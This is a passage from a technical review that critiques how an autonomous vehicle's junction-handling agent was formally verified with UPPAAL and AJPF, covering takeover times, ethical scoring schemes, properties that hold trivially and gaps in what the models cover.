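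That person would have very little time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 520 cases that found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with the means of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 30 mph a car covers about 36 metres in 2.72 seconds. If it braked hard instead, at 7 metres per second squared, it would stop within about 13 metres in under two seconds, before an average driver had taken control.

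A quick reaction also doesn't guarantee a good decision. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* found that drivers reacted faster in more urgent situations but took over less well, because they had too little time to take in the traffic around them. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning and most safely with seven. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* reports road tests of two existing vehicles in which the request to take over came only about half a second before the car left its lane.

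The German code counts against the proposal because the second scenario is an abrupt emergency handover to the driver. According to a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, the code requires designers of highly automated systems to rule out such handovers, and it requires autonomous vehicles to be able to stop by themselves in an emergency. The proposal also needs someone able to drive, but the 2021 article does not specify whether the AV-agent's vehicle carries a responsible driver or only passengers.

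Dennis and Fisher had worked on an alternative for uncrewed aircraft, in which the agent ranks harms and picks the least bad option. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes the resulting system, ETHAN, which chooses a plan that violates an ethical principle only if every other plan is worse. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) give the example of an emergency landing. The agent ranks harm to people as worst, then harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property, so it lands on an empty public road only if no empty field is available. Such a ranking would not settle the junction dilemma, because both options endanger people, but a designer could add a default, such as braking, so that the car would act at once.

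In their later design, Alves and colleagues replaced the four laws with numbers. The safety of road users and the safety of passengers are each worth 10 points and respect for the traffic rules is worth 9, while minor damage subtracts one or two points. Each plan's score is the value of a single consideration. With only a pedestrian in the road, braking scores 10 for safety and driving on scores 9 for obeying the rules, so the ethical agent recommends braking. With a car close behind, both plans score 10, and the tie again triggers a handover.

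This result depends on the agent counting only one consideration per plan. If it added up the values, as a utilitarian calculation normally would, driving on in the second case would score 19, for keeping the passengers safe and respecting the rule. Braking would score 10, for the pedestrian's safety, so the car would drive at the pedestrian. The design also lets the AV-agent question or reject a recommendation, which could take more of the available time.

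Dennis and Fisher later met a similar problem in their own smart home program. They had given people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1. During a simulated fire at night, the program would not evacuate the house. It followed a principle that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one, and the people inside needed the lights, which counted as a bad effect, to find their way out. Dennis and Fisher concluded that approval from the people affected is not enough to show that an ethical program is correct, because many of them would have accepted those numbers without noticing the consequence.

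The 2021 design left implementing the ethical agent for later. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a 2024 workshop in which Dennis and Fisher took part, describes "moral traffic agents" as an aim of current research. These agents are meant to resolve conflicts between ambiguous rules, competing goals and hazards.

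## Model checking the agent's behaviour

Alves and colleagues also used model checkers, which search every run of a model, because twelve simulated runs can miss a fault. They checked the design of the system with UPPAAL and the agent's code with AJPF. All 30 properties held, 18 of the design and 12 of the code. How much this proves depends on what the properties require and on what can happen in each model.

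### The design as five timed automata

The design consists of five timed automata. One represents the vehicle and one the junction, and three small ones represent the sign, a road user and the safe gap. They exchange signals, and the two automata that share a signal change state together. The vehicle communicates only with the junction automaton:

1. The vehicle approaches and receives a signal for either a Stop sign alone or a Stop sign with a Give Way sign.
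2. It starts its clock and watches for road users.
3. The junction automaton counts the road users who are crossing. It signals that the junction is free only when the count is zero.
4. If the junction is busy, the vehicle waits and then watches again.
5. If the junction is free, the vehicle checks for a safe gap. It enters if there is one, and otherwise goes back to waiting and watching.

The clock limits how long each stage may take:

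| Stage | Clock reading |
|---|---|
| Watching for road users | 0 to 3 |
| Waiting | 1 to 5 |
| Checking for a safe gap | 2 to 4 |
| Having entered | at least 2 |

The Highway Code gives no such limits, so the modellers chose them. They reasoned that a driver looks in at least two directions at a T junction and three at a crossroads, although a single look may show that the junction is busy. They then added one or two time units for the vehicle to act on what it sees. They did not say how many seconds a unit represents.

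Four of the UPPAAL properties check that the model keeps to these limits. Alves and colleagues concluded that the limits are reasonable and could become recommendations for a Digital Highway Code. The check is too weak to support that conclusion, because it shows only that the limits are consistent with the rest of the design. A design with every limit doubled would also pass if the figures in the properties were doubled. Choosing a sensible waiting time would require evidence from real traffic.

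### What the design properties require

| Properties | Requirement |
|---|---|
| p1 | The system never gets stuck. |
| p2–p5 | The vehicle and the junction stay in step. For example, a vehicle that may enter eventually does. |
| p6–p9 | The vehicle keeps to the clock limits. |
| p10, p13, p16 | While the vehicle watches, a road user is either crossing or away. |
| p11, p14, p17 | While somebody is crossing, the junction automaton is in one of five listed states. |
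| p12, p15, p18 | While somebody is crossing, the vehicle has not entered. |

The last three rows each contain one requirement, checked with one, two and three road users, so the 18 properties cover twelve different requirements. The versions of p10 for more road users are weaker than they look because they join the road users with "or". For example, p13 holds as long as one of the two road users is crossing or away, whatever state the other is in.

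The most important property for safety is p12:

```
A[] (RoadUser1.RU_crossing_RJ imply (not AV.AV_entered_RJ))
```

"A[]" means "in every run, at every moment". A reachable situation in which the road user is crossing and the vehicle has entered would refute p12, but UPPAAL found none.

The junction automaton's count partly explains this result, because the vehicle cannot go on to the gap check while anybody is crossing. But the vehicle must then check for a gap and move off, and at a real junction a pedestrian could step out in that time. This never happens in the model, as p11 shows. The five states in which p11 allows someone to be crossing do not include checking for a gap, having found one or letting the vehicle enter. UPPAAL therefore proved p12 for a junction where pedestrians stay off the road after the vehicle last checks for them.

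### What the program properties require

AJPF runs the Gwendolen code itself, together with a simulated environment written in Java. Wherever the environment makes a random choice, such as whether there is a road user, AJPF tries every outcome. The search ends even if the car could wait forever, because a car that looks again and finds the junction still busy returns to a state AJPF has already explored. For each property, AJPF found 703 new states and returned to a known one 201 times. It recorded eight end states, probably one for each combination of sign, road user and gap.

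| Properties | Requirement |
|---|---|
| ap1, ap2 | The agent adopts the goal of entering under the right rules. |
| ap3, ap5 | The agent eventually forms a belief about road users and, once the junction is free, about the gap. |
| ap4 | It waits only if it believes that a road user is in the way. |
| ap6–ap8 | It checks for a gap only if it believes that the junction is free. |
| ap9–ap12 | It enters only if it believes that nobody is in the way and there is a safe gap. |

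With B for "the agent believes", ap12 in shortened form is:

```
□(enter → ((B safe_gap ∨ B new_safe_gap) ∧ B no_road_user))
```

Two plans in the code contain the action "enter". The agent uses one when its first check finds a gap and the other when a later check does. Each plan has "no road user" in its guard and can run only after the agent learns of a gap. A programmer can see this by reading the code, but AJPF also verifies that no sequence of inputs from this environment leads the agent to enter without those beliefs. The printed formula is missing a bracket, so it is unclear whether "no road user" applies to both kinds of gap. The article's English explanation and the two plans apply it to both.

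| | UPPAAL | AJPF |
|---|---|---|
| Object checked | design | program |
| Properties that held | 18 of 18 | 12 of 12 |
| Road users | up to three | scenario 2: one in the car's way, two out of it |
| Time | at most 0.01 seconds | 6 to 10 seconds per property |
| Memory | at most about 49 MB | 598 to 899 MB per property |

### Properties that hold trivially

Two of the AJPF results are empty. In shortened form, with G for "the agent has the goal", ap1 is:

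```
(B sign ∧ B stopped) → □ G enter_under_170_and_171
```

The article explains this as a statement about any time the agent has stopped, but the formula has no "always" in front of it. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) gives the tool's rules for reading formulas. AJPF evaluates a formula from the first state of each run, and only a temporal operator can move the evaluation to a later state. The condition in ap1 has no such operator, so it concerns only the first state.

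In that state the agent already believes there is a sign, because its initial beliefs include the layout of the grid. It does not yet believe it has stopped, since Alves and colleagues list "stopped" and "given way" among the beliefs the agent adds during a run. The condition is therefore false, which makes the implication true. So ap1 holds whatever the agent does later, as does ap2, the matching property for rule 172.

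The successful check of ap1 supports this reading, because ap1 would fail with an "always" in front. At a Give Way sign the agent also believes that there is a sign and that it has stopped, but it adopts the goal for rule 172. Even at a Stop sign it would not keep the goal for rule 171 forever, because this is a "perform" goal, which a Gwendolen agent drops once it has carried out a suitable plan.

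A formula that does test the choice of rule is:

```
◇ B stop_sign → ◇ G enter_under_170_and_171
```

One property requires an agent that ever sees a Stop sign to adopt the matching goal at some time. The published plans seem to satisfy this property, but it is not among the 12 that AJPF checked. The evidence that the agent selects the right rule therefore comes from the code and the logs of the simulated runs.

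ap3 may be empty too. It applies when the agent believes that it is at the junction at square (1,0), whereas the description of the grid puts the waiting car at (0,1). If the program follows that description, the condition never becomes true.

An engineer could find such properties by deliberately breaking the program. For example, if they swapped the goals for the Stop and Give Way signs and ran AJPF again, ap1 and ap2 would still pass.

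### Beliefs and facts

p12 is about whether somebody is crossing, and ap12 is about what the agent believes. A pedestrian whom the sensors miss escapes both. The UPPAAL model has no sensor errors, since the vehicle always receives the true state of the junction. The AJPF property allows for a false belief but does not forbid acting on one. An agent that wrongly believes the road is clear satisfies ap12 even as it drives at somebody.

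Dennis and colleagues chose this kind of property on purpose. Where a traditional safety check would try to prove that nothing bad ever happens, theirs tries to prove that the agent never believes something bad is happening:

```
traditional:   □ ¬bad
theirs:        □ B ¬bad
```

Dennis and colleagues argue that a guarantee about the real world would depend on assumptions that even the modellers might overlook in their own model. The agent also replaces a human pilot or driver, so they want to know whether it would decide as a person would with the same information. Other engineers can analyse the sensors and controls with methods suited to those parts. This division of labour is reasonable, provided somebody does that analysis. At the junction, the proof covers only the agent's choice of action given its beliefs.

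The method also requires the simulated environment to give the agent every possible combination of inputs, to avoid assumptions about the world. Alves and colleagues followed this only in part, because their environment provides information about road users only when the agent looks for them, and about gaps only when it checks for one. The AJPF search therefore omits the case where a pedestrian appears during the gap check, as does the UPPAAL model. The published plans handle this case worst, because the agent does not look for road users again before it enters the junction.

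### The properties and the rules

All 30 properties differ from the temporal-logic formulas into which the project had translated the rules. ap12 improves on the translated formula for rule 170 because it forbids the agent to enter a junction unless it believes there is a gap, which the formula failed to do. The duty to give way is covered less directly. Under ap4, the agent waits only when it believes somebody is there, which rules out needless waiting but would allow an agent that never waits. ap10 makes up for this by forbidding the agent to enter while it believes that a road user is in the way.

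No property requires the car to stop at a Stop sign, although rule 171 makes this a legal duty. The closest is p6, which requires a vehicle that has entered the junction to have at least two units on its clock. p2 requires only that the vehicle is at the junction when it receives the signal to stop. ap1 refers to stopping, but it is empty, and in any case the agent adds the belief "stopped" when it reads the sign. Most of the effort went into rule 170, which is advice. Alves and colleagues classify 16 of the 18 UPPAAL properties as being about that rule.

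### The link between the two levels

A proof about the design carries over to the program only if the program behaves like the design. Alves and colleagues matched the two by hand in a table that pairs each state or signal of the vehicle automaton with a belief, perception or action in the code. They did not prove that the match is correct. Neither the clock limits in the design nor the separate plans for different rules in the code have a counterpart.

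Dennis and colleagues defend the loose connection between the two levels as modular. A user can check either level without the other, and a developer could implement the same design in another programming language. They accept that this means the whole system can't be verified together.

An earlier project linked the same two tools more closely. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) applied them to a convoy of vehicles that automatically follow a human-driven leader. They used AJPF to check each agent's decisions, for example that it never starts to change lane before it believes the leader has agreed. They used UPPAAL to check the timing of a whole platoon, including whether joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. They then proved that if every agent passes its own check and the platoon passes the timing check, the complete system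 has both sets of properties.

For the theorem to apply, the environment in the AJPF check must allow everything the real one could do, and the agents must have no timing of their own. No property may mix time with belief, as in "within five seconds the agent believes that it has finished". The junction properties would meet this last condition, since clocks appear only in UPPAAL and beliefs only in AJPF.

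Kamali and colleagues also drew their UPPAAL models by hand, but they wrote formulas describing the models' behaviour, apart from timing, and checked those formulas on the agent code. They took their time limits from an engineers' study, which gave 20 seconds, plus or minus five, for a lane change. The code they verified also controlled the simulated vehicles and the real one they were developing.

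A similar check would have shown that the published plans omit the second look for road users at the junction. The formula "whenever there is no gap, the vehicle later looks for road users again" holds for the design but not for the plans. A developer who relied on the UPPAAL results would not know about this omission.

### Larger junctions and more rules

Alves and colleagues modelled only one agent and three rules. They kept the grid small partly because model checking scales badly as the grid grows. They were more hopeful about UPPAAL, because they saw no real increase in time or memory with three road users and expected more to be feasible. They may be right, but times of a hundredth of a second are too short to show a trend.

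AJPF is more likely to be the bottleneck. Kamali and colleagues needed about 12 hours to verify an agent with it, while UPPAAL took less than three seconds on a platoon of a leader and three followers. When they added procedures for delayed messages between vehicles, AJPF could no longer verify any property. Each independent yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations, so three inputs give eight combinations at each step and ten give 1,024. The remaining junction rules would add inputs such as traffic lights and box markings.

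One possible remedy is to build the model in AJPF and check it with another tool. Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, extended AJPF to export its models to the model checkers SPIN and PRISM. They argue that this could make checking more efficient and would allow richer properties to be checked. PRISM handles probabilities, so an engineer could calculate how likely the car is to enter the junction in front of a pedestrian if its sensors miss one person in a thousand.

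### The authors' conclusions and later plans

Alves and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They do not claim that the 30 properties cover every possibility, but they believe that reliable vehicles that follow the rules will need this kind of verification. They recommend that a Digital Highway Code state the time limits that human drivers take for granted. Their own figures are arbitrary, but the advice is good because a program needs some limit on how long to wait.

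Dennis and colleagues also recommend agent languages and program model checking because the resulting traces show when and how the vehicle applied a rule. If a check found a run that ended in an accident, a regulator could follow the agent's decisions back and judge whether to change the program or the rule. They did not get to try this, because every property held and so neither tool produced a counterexample. They left the stage involving regulators for future work.

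A year later, Alves and Schwammberger drew new timed automata for rules 170 and 171. In the one for rule 170, the car checks again for pedestrians and possible collisions at the same moment as it checks for the gap, and returns to an earlier state if any check fails. This fixes much of the weakness in the 2021 program. They wrote the time limits as the symbols t₁ and t₂, without values. They also planned to run several rules side by side in UPPAAL to find conflicts, such as when a red light requires the car to stop but a green arrow permits it to turn.

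Alves also co-wrote *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022), which sets out a plan to combine formal proof with simulation and eventually road tests. Proof covers every case in a simplified model, while simulation covers fewer cases more realistically. In the simulation, a program would record the car's movements and test them against conditions taken from the Highway Code. For a left turn under rule 170, one test checks whether a pedestrian is immediately in front of the car as it crosses the end line of the side road. The test uses the pedestrian's actual position in the simulation, so it could catch a car that acts on a false belief.

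Schwammberger and colleagues propose concentrating the simulated tests on cases at the limits of a proof's assumptions. For p12, that would mean testing a pedestrian who steps out just after the car last looks. They describe the method but report no results.
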